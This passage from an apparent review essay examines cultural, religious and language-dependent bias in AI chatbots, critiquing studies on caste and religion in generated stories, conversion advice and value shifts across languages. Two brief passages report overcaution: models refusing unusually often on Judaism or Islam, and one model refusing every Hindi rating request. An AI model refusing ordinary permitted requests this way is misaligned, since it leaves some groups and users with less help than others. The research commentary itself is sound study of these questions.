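The evidence for homogenisation is the similarity between each model's average pieces for different traditions, which ranged from 0.52 to 0.66. Rathore considers this high for such different traditions, but the paper gives no equivalent figure for the authentic texts. Short pieces of the same length by the same model are also inevitably somewhat similar, and averaging them before comparison raises the score further by removing many of their differences.

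Prompts in the regional language produced pieces less similar to the authentic texts. For the Rajasthani epic, similarity fell from 0.73 to 0.47. Models may know these traditions better in English, but the drop may also come from how similarity was measured. All the authentic passages were English translations, and the software that compared them with the pieces had learned mainly from English, so a faithful retelling in Hindi might score badly just for being in Hindi. Rathore acknowledges this problem, which would have been simple to check by translating the pieces into English before measuring them. The study is best read as a pilot because it used only 54 pieces and no significance tests.

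### Is the knowledge missing or unused?

Researchers disagree about whether models lack knowledge of poorly covered cultures or have it and don't bring it up. The case for missing data can be set out in four premises:

1. Training text covers some cultures much more thoroughly than others.
2. The less often a fact appears, the less likely a model is to learn it.
3. When a model hasn't learned a local fact, it falls back on generic answers or better-covered cultures.
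4. This accounts for most of the skew in the answers people get.

Some languages have much less data than others, even within one country. Naous and colleagues searched Wikidata, an open database, for Indian dishes and found 253 with names in Hindi but only 24 with names in Malayalam.

The second is true of small models but much less so of large ones. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the article's text up to that fact, then either letting it continue the text or asking it about the fact. They checked whether it could recall the fact by asking about it without the article, in different wordings and in both directions (which band first played at a certain club, and where that band first played).

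The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, failed to store 85% of the facts. The 27-billion-parameter version failed to store 23%, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only 2 to 5%. But these last two models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts unless they reasoned before answering.

Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages, nearly as many as the 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. But without reasoning first, it could recall only 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages, compared with 85% from the most-visited. Reasoning added 20 points for the rare facts and 11 for the common ones.

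Differences in model size may explain why the two camps disagree. OLMo-7B is a small model, and small models fail to store many facts. The largest models may store the same facts but not produce them without help. Thin coverage matters in both cases, because a fact that appears rarely in the training data is harder to recall even once a model has stored it. Wikipedia is an easy test, though, because many village customs don't have a page at all.

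Li and colleagues' results support the third premise for food, but much more weakly for clothing. The main dispute is about the fourth premise, and the best evidence against that premise comes from the second part of *TALES*. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 540 stories set in India, and 108 annotators who knew the places and languages found at least one problem in 88% of them. That figure includes spelling mistakes and plot holes as well as cultural errors.

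Bhagat and colleagues then turned the problems into 1,683 questions. One story placed the statue of Paona Brajabashi, a hero of Manipur, at the Polo Ground, so the matching question asked where the statue stands. On average, the models answered 77% of the questions correctly in English and 60% in Indian languages. On English questions drawn from their own stories, they scored between 71% and 87%, which suggests that they often contained the knowledge needed to avoid their mistakes.

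A model could guess on the 43% of English questions that were true-or-false or multiple-choice, but if it missed the rest, it would score only about 15%. A bigger concern is that each question identifies the detail that matters, whereas a model writing a story has to recognize without a cue that the location of a statue needs care. This difference is consistent with the unused-knowledge view, but it means that a right answer shows only that the model can recall the fact when cued.

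The Indian stories also contain evidence of missing data. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had more problems than those set in cities of over a million, and cultural and factual errors increased the most. Logical errors, which don't depend on local knowledge, showed no consistent trend.

When a model can recognise correct answers but not produce them, researchers disagree about whether it lacks the knowledge or fails to use it. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), GPT-4o mini got 87% of multiple-choice questions right, but only 2.3% of its open-ended answers were fully correct. Bhagat and colleagues might call this unused knowledge, but the Igbo paper concludes that models haven't learned Igbo culture in any language. That could be right, since a model can often rule out wrong options without knowing much about the subject, although "fully correct"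 is a demanding standard.

Experiments that help a model without giving it new facts are more informative. In a small trial in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), models translated better when they first listed and explained the culturally specific items in a sentence, then used those notes to translate it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) found that models could work out a user's background but didn't adapt their answers to it unless guided to reason about it. In *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 8B recognised taboos when asked about them but broke the same taboos when answering English questions that raised them only indirectly.

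*CultureScope* (2025), however, found that extra reasoning didn't reliably improve answers about culture, and that models improved only when the prompt supplied enough relevant facts. The first result is stronger evidence that the models lacked knowledge, because supplying facts would also help a model that just needed reminding.

When a small change in the prompt brings out the right answer, as with GPT-4o and Japan's green pumpkins, the better explanation is that the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it. This also explains why models can correct many of their own stories. Missing data better explains why OLMo-7B had memorised no Yemeni clothing and why small towns fare worse than cities. It may also be why models in the DiSCo study did poorly on Northern Nigeria's customs even when told that the user was there. Neither explanation fits makloube, a word that appears more than often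 enough in the training data but that the model mistakes for a different one.

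## How chatbots describe religions and leave them out

A model may have learned a great deal about a religion and still give a skewed account of it. Four faults are common:

- A majority branch stands for the whole faith when a reply presents that branch's rule as everyone's. An example is a reply that says Muslims fold their hands in prayer, though Shia Muslims and some Sunnis keep theirs at their sides.
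- A stereotype attaches a trait to a group as if all its members shared it, as when a story turns violent because its characters are Muslim.
- An omission leaves a group or its view out of an answer where it would be relevant.
- Unequal encouragement means supporting a move towards one faith more than a comparable move towards another.

Except for stereotypes, these faults are hard to see in a single reply. One story about a Hindu wedding in India is unremarkable, but the pattern is noticeable when a chatbot writes a hundred in a row. Similarly, a warning about converting can seem like ordinary caution until someone asks about the reverse conversion and gets a different answer.

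### One branch for the whole faith

A chatbot that gives a Shia user the Sunni time for ending the fast is treating the majority branch's practice as if it applied to all Muslims. Raza Merchant built hyder.ai because general-purpose chatbots answered Shia Muslims' questions poorly. He told Brown that where rulings differ, hyder.ai is meant to identify the scholarly position it is giving instead of presenting one opinion as binding on everyone. Merchant has a commercial interest in this criticism, but Zahra Takhshid, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, holds a similar view. According to the center's *::Roundtable:: ChatGPT and the Marjaʿ* (2025), she thinks AI can help with routine religious questions but lacks contextual understanding. A marjaʿ is a senior jurist whose rulings many Shia Muslims follow. These jurists disagree with one another, so knowing that a user is Shia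 doesn't always determine which ruling applies.

The best available numbers show less bias than these complaints suggest. *SectEval* (Maheshwari, Gajkeshwar and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 88 questions on which Sunni and Shia Islam differ, each with one Sunni and one Shia option. A model that always followed the majority would pick the Sunni option nearly every time. In English, the models picked it between 43.5% of the time (Llama 4 Scout) and 57% (two small models). Tossing a coin 88 times would usually give between 40% and 60% heads, so none of these results shows a clear preference.

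The researchers stress that some models changed which option they favored when the questions were in Hindi. GPT-4o's Sunni share rose from 48% to 56%, a change of only about seven questions. DeepSeek V3's rise from 44% to 60% is harder to dismiss, and Llama 3.2 3B reached 75%. Across the models, the Sunni option was chosen more often on fasting, pilgrimage and marriage (58% in English and 66% in Hindi), while the Shia option was chosen more often on history and faith.

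However, a forced choice is a poor test of this fault because it shows the model both answers, whereas a user who asks an open question may never learn that there are two. The study is better evidence of whether models can identify the Shia answers. When the prompt said "I am from Iran", Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of Sunni answers in English fell to 9%, so it could identify the Shia option on most questions. This supports Merchant's view that the problem is more a lack of context than a lack of information, at least for larger models. Llama 3.2 3B, asked in Hindi, still gave the Sunni answer 78% of the time for a user from Iran.

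### Births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states

*How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (Seth, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) is based on 7,200 stories by GPT-4 Turbo, which was asked to write 500 words about birth, wedding and death rituals in Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Odisha and Rajasthan. Half the prompts also asked it to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. Each prompt had three versions. The baseline version started afresh every time, while the other two showed the model its earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. The model wrote 100 stories for each combination of ritual, state, caste instruction and prompt version.

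The researchers worked out each story's religion from its gods, rituals and places of worship, and set aside the roughly 8% that were unclear. For caste, they used the Indian government's categories. By the paper's figures, Scheduled Castes, which include Dalits, make up about 25% of the population, Scheduled Tribes 9% and Other Backward Classes 35%. That leaves a little under a third for the "General" castes, such as Brahmins and Rajputs.

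In the baseline stories about births, the General castes were overrepresented relative to their share of the state's population by 34 percentage points in Odisha and 54 in Uttar Pradesh. For deaths, the excess ranged from 23 points in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh. The stories therefore used a minority to represent everyone, and it was the group with the most status and presumably the most written about it.

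Asking for variety sometimes pushed General castes below their real share in Rajasthan and Odisha, but in the birth stories for Uttar Pradesh they could still be 43 percentage points above it.

The baseline stories had too many Hindus for every ritual in every state, and asking for variety made little difference outside Odisha. This matters more in some states than in others. In the 2011 census, which the researchers used for comparison, Muslims were about 19% of Uttar Pradesh's population, so a hundred stories set there should include about 19 Muslim families. Odisha was about 94% Hindu, so even an entirely Hindu set of stories would overstate the Hindu share by only about six percentage points.

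The variety in the Odisha stories was superficial. Many of the new stories were about "tribal" rituals but named no tribe, a clear case of homogenisation. GPT-4 also invented caste names at a rate of 18% for Odisha, compared with 2 to 5% for the other states.

Marriages between castes, which many Indian families still oppose, were far more common in the stories than in life. The researchers suspect that GPT-4 chose the bride's caste and the groom's separately. If p is each caste group's share of the population, the chance that two independently chosen people belong to different groups is

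Σ p × (1 − p)

With three equal groups, that comes to two thirds. The rates in the stories were mostly close to what the formula predicts for each state. GPT-4 seems to have assigned characters a caste that had little effect on whom they would marry.

Seth and colleagues argue that more varied training data may not fix the imbalance. They reason that plenty of digitised text by and about Indian Muslims exists, on Wikipedia and elsewhere, so scarcity can't explain why Muslims hardly appear. They think the model turns a modest lead in the data into near-total dominance, which they call a "winner-take-all" effect. If so, adding Muslim stories would change little until they came close to outnumbering Hindu ones.

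This is plausible, but the researchers couldn't examine GPT-4's training data, and English text about Indian rituals may be much more Hindu than India's population is. The software that picks each word is unlikely to be the cause, because they ran it at a temperature of 1. Instruction tuning could have narrowed the range of stories, and comparing GPT-4 with its base model would help to show whether it did. The researchers also point out that anyone who asks for a story about a Muslim wedding can get one, but they object that Muslims shouldn't have to ask.

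### Stereotypes in older and newer models

Research on religious stereotypes in language models grew quickly from 2021, when Abubakar Abid and colleagues had GPT-3 complete sentences about Muslims. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of the completions involved violence, compared with 5 to 15% for other religious groups. A follow-up in 2022 found that the association persisted despite training meant to remove it and came back when prompts used common Muslim names instead of the word "Muslim".

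In 2024, Flor Miriam Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tested Llama and Mistral models on six religions. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that the models stereotyped Eastern religions and refused unusually often when the subject was Judaism or Islam. Refusing prevents an insult but leaves Jews and Muslims with fewer answers than everyone else.

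*When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that still found a disproportionate link between Islam and violence. Stereotypes can also take milder forms. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, had four models from 2024 invent profiles of people. GPT-4o mini made 46% of the people with typically Black American names Muslim, although about 2% of Black Americans are Muslim. It made 80% of those with typically White names Jewish. Each of the model's percentages comes from only 50 profiles, so the choice of names may have had a large effect.

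In the same profiles, GPT-4o mini made none of 500 men Hindu or Jewish. It made 1% of them Muslim, which is about right for the United States.

Chatbots' newer abilities could make stereotypes more or less common. *MIRAGE* (2026) audits recent models for anti-Muslim bias when they reason before answering, act as agents or draw on the news. It cites a 2023 study that found step-by-step reasoning could make stereotyped responses substantially more common. News is also a risk, because a model that has just retrieved reports of an attack may describe Muslims differently from one that hasn't.

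### How often models mention religion

Wingate and colleagues studied whether models mention religion when people ask for help with everyday life. The researchers work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints; at Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva, which have Baptist, Catholic and Jewish roots; and at the B. H. Roberts Foundation, which helped fund the study.

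Most of their questions came from WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 ChatGPT conversations. Models filtered these for serious personal questions that didn't mention religion but whose answers would probably be incomplete without it. After a manual review, 205 remained. The researchers added 138 from Latter-day Saint, Jewish, Protestant and Catholic sources.

They then showed each of 1,125 American adults ten of the 343 questions. People rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). The final test consists of the 150 questions for which people's expectations differed most from models' answers. Examples include "How can I get over my depression?" and "How to practice forgiveness?"

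Twenty-seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question once. Another copy of Gemini judged whether each reply contained a religious reference, counting even passing mentions. On average, 8.4% of replies had one. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion more than the others. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) gives the comparison for three subjects.

| Subject | People expected religion | Models mentioned it |
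|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics | 45% | 5% |

The gap is probably real, but these numbers exaggerate it because the researchers kept the questions with the greatest mismatch. The 8.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often models mention religion in everyday advice overall.

The percentages for people are also less certain than they look. The average rating was about 3, which meant "maybe", and the paper doesn't explain how it converted ratings into a yes or no. The survey asked about a conversation "between two ordinary people", and someone may expect a neighbour to mention prayer without wanting a chatbot to do so.

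The judge may also have been too strict. One of the two replies printed as examples of complete silence is GPT-5.4's advice to someone who had made a lot of mistakes. It suggests talking to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor", and a spiritual advisor should count under a rule that accepts any religious leader.

Wingate and colleagues claim that models treat religion as philosophy, mentioning it in answers about death or truth but not in practical advice on marriage or grief. But the paper is inconsistent about grief, which one part lists among the subjects where models mentioned religion most and another lists among those where they mentioned it least. The figures in the table match the first list.

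### Is it a bias to say nothing about religion?

Suppose someone whose mother has just died asks how to cope and gives no hint of any faith. A reply that mentions friends, a therapist and a support group would be fine for an atheist, but for a Catholic it leaves out the priest who will conduct the funeral.

Wingate complains, as Axios reports it, that models readily send people to a friend or a therapist but not to the clergy of any faith. Calling this a bias doesn't require the chatbot to take a religious view. Recommending a therapist is already a judgment about where help comes from, and a chatbot that always recommends therapists and never clergy favours one kind of help. The survey gives the complaint some support, since even people who weren't religious gave the questions moderate ratings.

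However, a user who wants a religious answer can ask for one, and many people would find unrequested religion intrusive, particularly in grief. A chatbot that names a religion also has to guess which one the user follows. Suggesting a pastor assumes the user is Protestant, so a careless attempt to fix the omission could worsen the tendency to treat a religion's majority branch as the default. How much religion people expect also depends on the country. The survey covered only Americans, and answers from Sweden or Nigeria would probably be very different.

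The case for mentioning religion depends on the question. If a reply lists people to turn to, adding "or a religious leader, if you have one" takes a few words, assumes nothing and helps a lot of people, so leaving it out is a small but real omission. The case is weaker for moral questions, such as whether friends may lie to each other, because a reply can agree with what most religions teach without naming any of them. Wingate and colleagues acknowledge that their count would miss such agreement.

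Chatbots are usually right to leave religion out of answers to factual questions. In the other printed example of a reply that does this, the chatbot answers "How old is the universe?" with 13.8 billion years and the evidence for it. That answer isn't incomplete just because the survey respondents expected religion to come up, since they were only predicting what would come up in conversation. A test that counts this reply as a failure therefore measures something other than bias.

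The researchers found almost nothing about religion in OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for their models, so they think the models' omission of religion is probably a by-product of training that favours therapeutic and procedural advice. They don't claim that the models are hostile to religion. They also don't want religion in every answer, and suggest offering religious resources as one option or asking whether the user would like them.

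### Advice on changing religion

Israelsen and colleagues tested whether models encourage some conversions more than others. The team is from Brigham Young University and the B. H. Roberts Foundation, and two of its funders also paid for the omission study. The researchers used 14 religious positions, including atheism and agnosticism, which gave 182 ordered pairs. For each pair, a simulated user said they had belonged to one all their life but felt drawn towards the other, and asked for the model's thoughts.

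Twenty models gave a total of 3,640 replies. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). Six people also scored 28 of the replies, and their scores agreed closely with GPT-5.4's.

For each religion r, let J be the average score when the user is thinking of joining it, and L the average when the user is thinking of leaving. Then

preference for r = J − L

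asymmetry of a model = average of |J − L| over the 14 religions

If a model's replies average 5 for joining a religion and 3.5 for leaving it, the preference is +1.5. A model that encourages or discourages every conversion can have an asymmetry of zero. This measure is sensible because the researchers take no position on whether a chatbot should encourage people to convert. Claude models tended to discourage conversions, while the other models tended to encourage them.

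On average, models favoured Catholicism, the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, atheism and agnosticism. All 20 models favoured Catholicism and disfavoured Jehovah's Witnesses, but they agreed much less about most of the others. Buddhism averaged about even only because opposing preferences cancelled out. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 strongly disfavoured it. Atheism scored low even though models supported people who wanted to become atheists, because they supported those leaving atheism more.

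Some of the differences were large. Grok 4.20 told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism not to rush and to avoid "spiritual tourism", an answer that scored 2, but it told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that the feeling "may be what Christians call grace", an answer that scored 7.

The finding that every model showed some asymmetry is weaker evidence than it sounds. Absolute values can't be negative, so random variation in the replies alone would produce a score above zero. The patterns also lasted across repeated runs and changes of wording, which is better evidence.

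The preferences must also add up to zero, because leaving one religion in this test always means joining another. Suppose a model scores every conversion 4, except that it gives 2 for joining the Jehovah's Witnesses and 6 for leaving them. Their preference is −4, and each of the other 13 religions gets about +0.3 even though the model favours none of them. So a small positive preference may only reflect how the model treats another faith. This effect can't explain why Catholicism ranked above Hinduism, since both would get the same boost.

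*When Personalization Becomes Bias* describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers had models simulate debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew. The Christian won disproportionately often, whether the prompts were in Arabic, English or Russian.

### Can real differences between faiths justify the asymmetry?

Israelsen and colleagues say that not every asymmetry in chatbot answers about religions is a bias. They give the example of religions that don't accept new members, where a chatbot is accurate if it makes joining sound difficult. Leaving a religion can also be dangerous in one country and unremarkable in another, and the test questions didn't say where the user lived.

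Jehovah's Witnesses are the hardest case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 warned a Jewish user about the group's failed prophecies and the heavy psychological toll that former members report. Members who leave may lose contact with family and friends. Someone thinking of joining would want to know that, but it is also a reason to be careful about leaving, which models nevertheless encouraged. The risk of losing family and friends therefore justifies the low scores for joining much better than the high scores for leaving, unless the scores also reflect a judgment that membership itself is harmful. That judgment may be defensible, but it goes well beyond describing the risks of leaving.

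Other asymmetries are harder to excuse. Grok told both its users that Catholicism and Buddhism offer radically different accounts of reality, but that difference is the same in both directions, so it can't explain a 2 one way and a 7 the other. Differences between faiths also can't explain why models disagree about the same faith, as when GPT-5.4 presents Buddhism as more demanding than Gemini does.

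The variation in scores also supports this. The religions involved accounted for 30% of it, and another 21% came from particular models treating particular religions differently. Real differences between religions could explain much of the 30%, but probably not much of the 21%, because models that relied only on those differences would treat a given religion similarly.

### Why small faiths got opposite results

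The amount of text about a religion can't explain the ranking on its own. Models favoured the Bahá'í Faith despite its thin coverage. It has several million followers, far fewer than Catholicism, which models also favoured. Jehovah's Witnesses are also a small group, but they came last.

How favorably a chatbot describes a religion might depend on who wrote the text it was trained on. Much of what people can read about the Bahá'í Faith comes from its own members or from sympathetic introductions, while former members, courts and journalists have written a great deal about Jehovah's Witnesses. A small body of favorable text could produce favorable answers, much as ChatGPT ranked Iran first for poetry. Israelsen and colleagues didn't examine any training data, so this is a guess, but researchers could check it in an open collection such as Dolma.

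Another possible explanation is that Bahá'ís accept the founders of several earlier religions as messengers of God, so a convert to the faith may feel they have less to give up. Gemini 3.1 Pro told a Hindu user that becoming Bahá'í was "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". But Gemini was just as warm about leaving, and told a Bahá'í drawn to Buddhism that this was "a natural and enriching step". Such openness should raise the scores for both joining and leaving, and so leave the preference near zero.

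The scoring may also have inflated Gemini's results. GPT-5.4 rated Gemini's replies 0.8 points higher on average than the human readers did. For example, it gave the reply to the Hindu user a 7, while the readers gave it a 5.7. GPT-5.4's scores for the other models' replies were close to the readers' scores.

The researchers think that the later stages of training shaped these preferences, because models differed more than they would expect from pretraining alone. But developers also use different pretraining data, which could also explain the differences. Still, some replies are hard to explain by how much the training data covered a religion. When an agnostic felt drawn to the Latter-day Saints, Claude Sonnet 4.6 advised reading critically and talking to former members as well as devoted ones. DeepSeek Chat v3.1 answered as if it were a member, writing "we believe in continuing revelation"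 and suggesting that the Holy Spirit might be at work. Both models had probably learned the main facts about the church, but Claude took the role of an adviser and DeepSeek that of a missionary.

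## How the language of a question changes the values in the answer

Claude and DeepSeek gave very different advice to the agnostic drawn to the Latter-day Saints. A single model's advice can also change when the user switches languages.

*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's values as the "normative considerations stated or demonstrated" in its responses. The definition covers what the text expresses and doesn't require the model to care about anything. Suppose a woman asks whether to turn down a job abroad because her parents are ageing. The amount of unpaid leave the law allows is a fact, and an expression of sympathy at the start of the reply is a matter of tone. The reply expresses values when it presents something as a good reason, such as her duty as a daughter or her own ambitions, and when it gives one reason more weight than another.

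### Claude in 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 real conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. Anthropic divided the sample evenly among three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations per model in each language.

Huang and colleagues had found 3,307 values in earlier conversations, and the researchers grouped these by hand into 339. A Claude model then marked each of the 339 as present or absent in every conversation. Some values tend to appear together, such as warmth and encouragement, and the researchers used these patterns to build four axes.

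| Axis | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Going along with what the user wants (most in Arabic) | Guarding against risk and harm (most in English) |
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement and care (most in Hindi and Arabic) | Accuracy and precision (most in English and Russian) |
| Depth or brevity | Explaining at length (English) | Doing only what the user asked (Arabic) |
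| Candour or execution | Admitting errors and uncertainty (Dutch) | Giving a polished, confident answer (Indonesian) |

Claude's answers differed most across languages in whether they favoured warmth or rigour, and candour or execution. Claude was more likely to joke and praise people's ideas in Hindi and Arabic, and to challenge assumptions and ask for evidence in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of how good it is.

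People who write in Hindi may want help with different things from people who write in Russian, so Anthropic adjusted for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the four axes capture about 15% of the remaining variation in Claude's values among conversations. That 15% includes differences from any cause, and language accounts for only part of it.

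Averages like these are a poor guide to any one reply. Anthropic measured the differences between models in the same way, and Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 differed by 0.38 standard deviations on deference or caution. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one only about 61% of the time.

A bigger weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models in the study, did the labelling. If it labels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, it will rate Claude as warmer in Hindi regardless of what Claude advises. Anthropic checked for this with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but, as The Decoder notes, couldn't rule out some remaining bias. The adjustments may also have missed differences between users, such as age and profession.

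The axes also mix values with tone. Encouragement and brevity are mostly tone, since a warm reply and a blunt one can both advise against the business plan. Anthropic isn't sure how much of the variation is desirable. Some of it may reflect the conversational norms of each language, and some may arise because Anthropic's training worked less well in languages with less data.

### The same question in translation

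Experiments avoid the problem of different users by asking the same question in several languages. In a small informal test from March 2026, two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and its mini version) and two Anthropic models (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) rated how "important and positive" topics are for society, from 0 to 100. Each model rated each topic 20 times in each of four languages.

In Arabic, the models generally gave lower ratings to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and they gave higher ratings to Islam, Christianity and religion in general. Ratings for gender equality, democracy and free speech changed less. In Chinese, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 rated homosexuality relatively high, which doesn't seem to reflect public opinion in China.

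The typical spread of a topic's ratings across languages was 6.0 points for GPT-5.4 and 6.9 for Opus 4.6, compared with 4.2 for each of the other two models, but this difference was not statistically significant. Sonnet 4.6 rated nearly everything between 60 and 70, except in Hindi, where it refused every time. The question is also a problem, because a topic can be important without being positive. Religion does matter more in Arabic-speaking societies, and a higher rating for it in Arabic might reflect only that.

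Piper (2025) found much less variation in *Do AIs think differently in different languages?* Piper took 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values, and hired translators to put them into five languages. Some were survey questions and others were requests for advice. ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 mostly gave the same liberal, secular answers in every language. For example, ChatGPT gave nearly the same advice each time to a parent who didn't "believe in" their son being gay, telling them to avoid judgment and reconsider.

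There were exceptions. When a user wanted to attend a protest that their sister thought dangerous, DeepSeek helped them reassure her in English, but in Chinese it also tried to talk the user out of going. ChatGPT didn't do this in Chinese, so the language alone can't be the reason.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a rating can fall by ten points without changing the advice. Piper also noticed that Claude reasoned in English before replying in the user's language. If other models do the same, their answers should vary less between languages when they reason before replying.

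### One speaker or many?

*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) describes two rival hypotheses about multilingual models. Under the polyglot hypothesis, a model normally expresses the same opinions in different languages, as a person who speaks both Czech and French would. Under the multitude hypothesis, a model behaves as if it contained a separate speaker for each language, with its own opinions.

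The researchers tested this with 24 questions from the European Values Study, a survey that professional interviewers had already used in all eight of the languages tested. For each question, they tried all 120 orders of the five possible answers, two ways of labelling them and three ways of ending the prompt, which makes 5,760 prompts per question across the eight languages. They varied the prompts because an answer that changes when the options are reordered does not reflect a stable opinion in any language. Of more than 30 open models, only seven were consistent enough to study further.

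To measure the effect of language, the researchers calculated

information from language = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty once the language is known

The result is zero if a model answers the same way in every language, and high if its answers are stable within each language but differ between languages. On average, knowing the language removed between about a sixth and a third of the uncertainty about the answer, depending on the model.

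Answers varied much more on some questions than on others. In all eight languages, the most common answer from all seven models was to disagree that employers should prefer men to women. The models agreed almost as consistently that gay couples make equally good parents. Answers were split on work and family, including whether having children is a duty and whether people need a job to develop their talents. On whether work should come before spare time, Llama 3.1 70B agreed in two languages, disagreed in three and was neutral in three.

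Labat and colleagues suggest that safety training gives models a firm position on discrimination and the environment but not on work and family. This is plausible, but the views expressed in text across eight European languages may already differ less on discrimination than on the duty to have children. Comparing tuned models with their base versions would help settle this, but the base versions were too inconsistent for a useful comparison.

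*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) found less order than we would expect if a model were a multitude of speakers, each with recognisable opinions. In the study, 11 models wrote about 14 topics in 16 languages, without reasoning first. For each topic, a model wrote some passages in favour, some against and some that were meant to be neutral. Software then located the neutral passages between the other two kinds. This shows whether a model's idea of neutral, relative to its own account of the two sides, shifts between languages.

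The values in the answers did shift with the language of the question, but 88% of the variation came from differences between prompts in the same language on the same topic. Of the remaining 12%, language accounted for 62%, the topic alone for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Nearly all of the language effect depended on the topic. For example, answers to Portuguese and Chinese questions were far apart on public transport, but on other topics they were closer together or their order was reversed. Asking in Portuguese therefore did not move the models' answers in the same direction on every topic.

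The models also shifted in similar ways. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh model's pattern of shifts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.61, although the developers were in five countries. The models may have learned from similar text, but some of the similarity could also come from the translated prompts, which were the same for every model. Replacing one word in a prompt with a near-synonym moved the neutral passages more than half as far as changing the language did.

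*Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) tested models on 86,400 items in six languages. Each item was a dilemma between a Chinese social value and a conflicting choice. Answers to the same dilemma differed by language, and the preferences also depended on the model.

On this evidence, neither hypothesis is right in general. Models give nearly the same answers across languages on subjects such as sex discrimination. On many other subjects, the answers change with the language, but they don't form a consistent outlook for each language.

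### Why the answers don't match the speakers

If a model's answers change in Hindi, it is tempting to assume that they become more like the answers of Hindi speakers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, measured the two things separately:

shift = distance from the model's English answer to its new answer

movement towards people = distance from the English answer to people's answers − distance from the new answer to people's answers

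Suppose a model answers a question with 6 out of 10 in English, and Hindi speakers average 8. If it answers 4 in Hindi, it has moved two points further from the Hindi speakers' average.

The researchers put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in seven languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing the language shifted the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on average. Shifts towards and away from the answers of that language's speakers roughly cancelled out, with net movement towards them ranging from −0.034 for Qwen3 to +0.012 for Gemini.

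Stating the user's country worked somewhat better, producing movement of −0.007 to +0.038. Asking the model to predict how someone from the country would answer produced movement of 0.019 to 0.075. These results resemble Veselovsky and colleagues' finding that models localise facts better when the prompt names the country.

Even the best of these figures are small next to the starting distances of 0.31 to 0.37. Some of that distance would remain however well a model knew the country, because each model gave a single answer and the researchers compared it with the full range of people's answers. If 60% of a country says yes and 40% says no, a model that says yes is still 0.4 away.

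The mismatch likely has several causes. The text in a language does not represent its speakers evenly, since some people publish far more than others and some of the text is translated from English. Many languages are also spoken in more than one country, and tuning may push the answers in the same direction everywhere.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, gave ten models 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Both the language and a stated cultural perspective changed the answers, but the models still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Stating a country's perspective brought answers closer to those of its people than using its language did, and doing both worked no better than stating the perspective in English.

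The list of countries is odd, because Japanese and Dutch values are not especially alike. The researchers also report that models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on matters such as social tolerance. A model that often picks the middle option will resemble any country whose averages are near the middle, so some of the resemblance could be accidental.

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o mini how justifiable 13 things are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). They compared its average answers in each language with those of people in countries where that language is spoken. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's answers varied much less between countries than people's did, and stayed close to the range typical of rich Western democracies. It condemned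 tax cheating and bribery almost everywhere, more strongly than people do. On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

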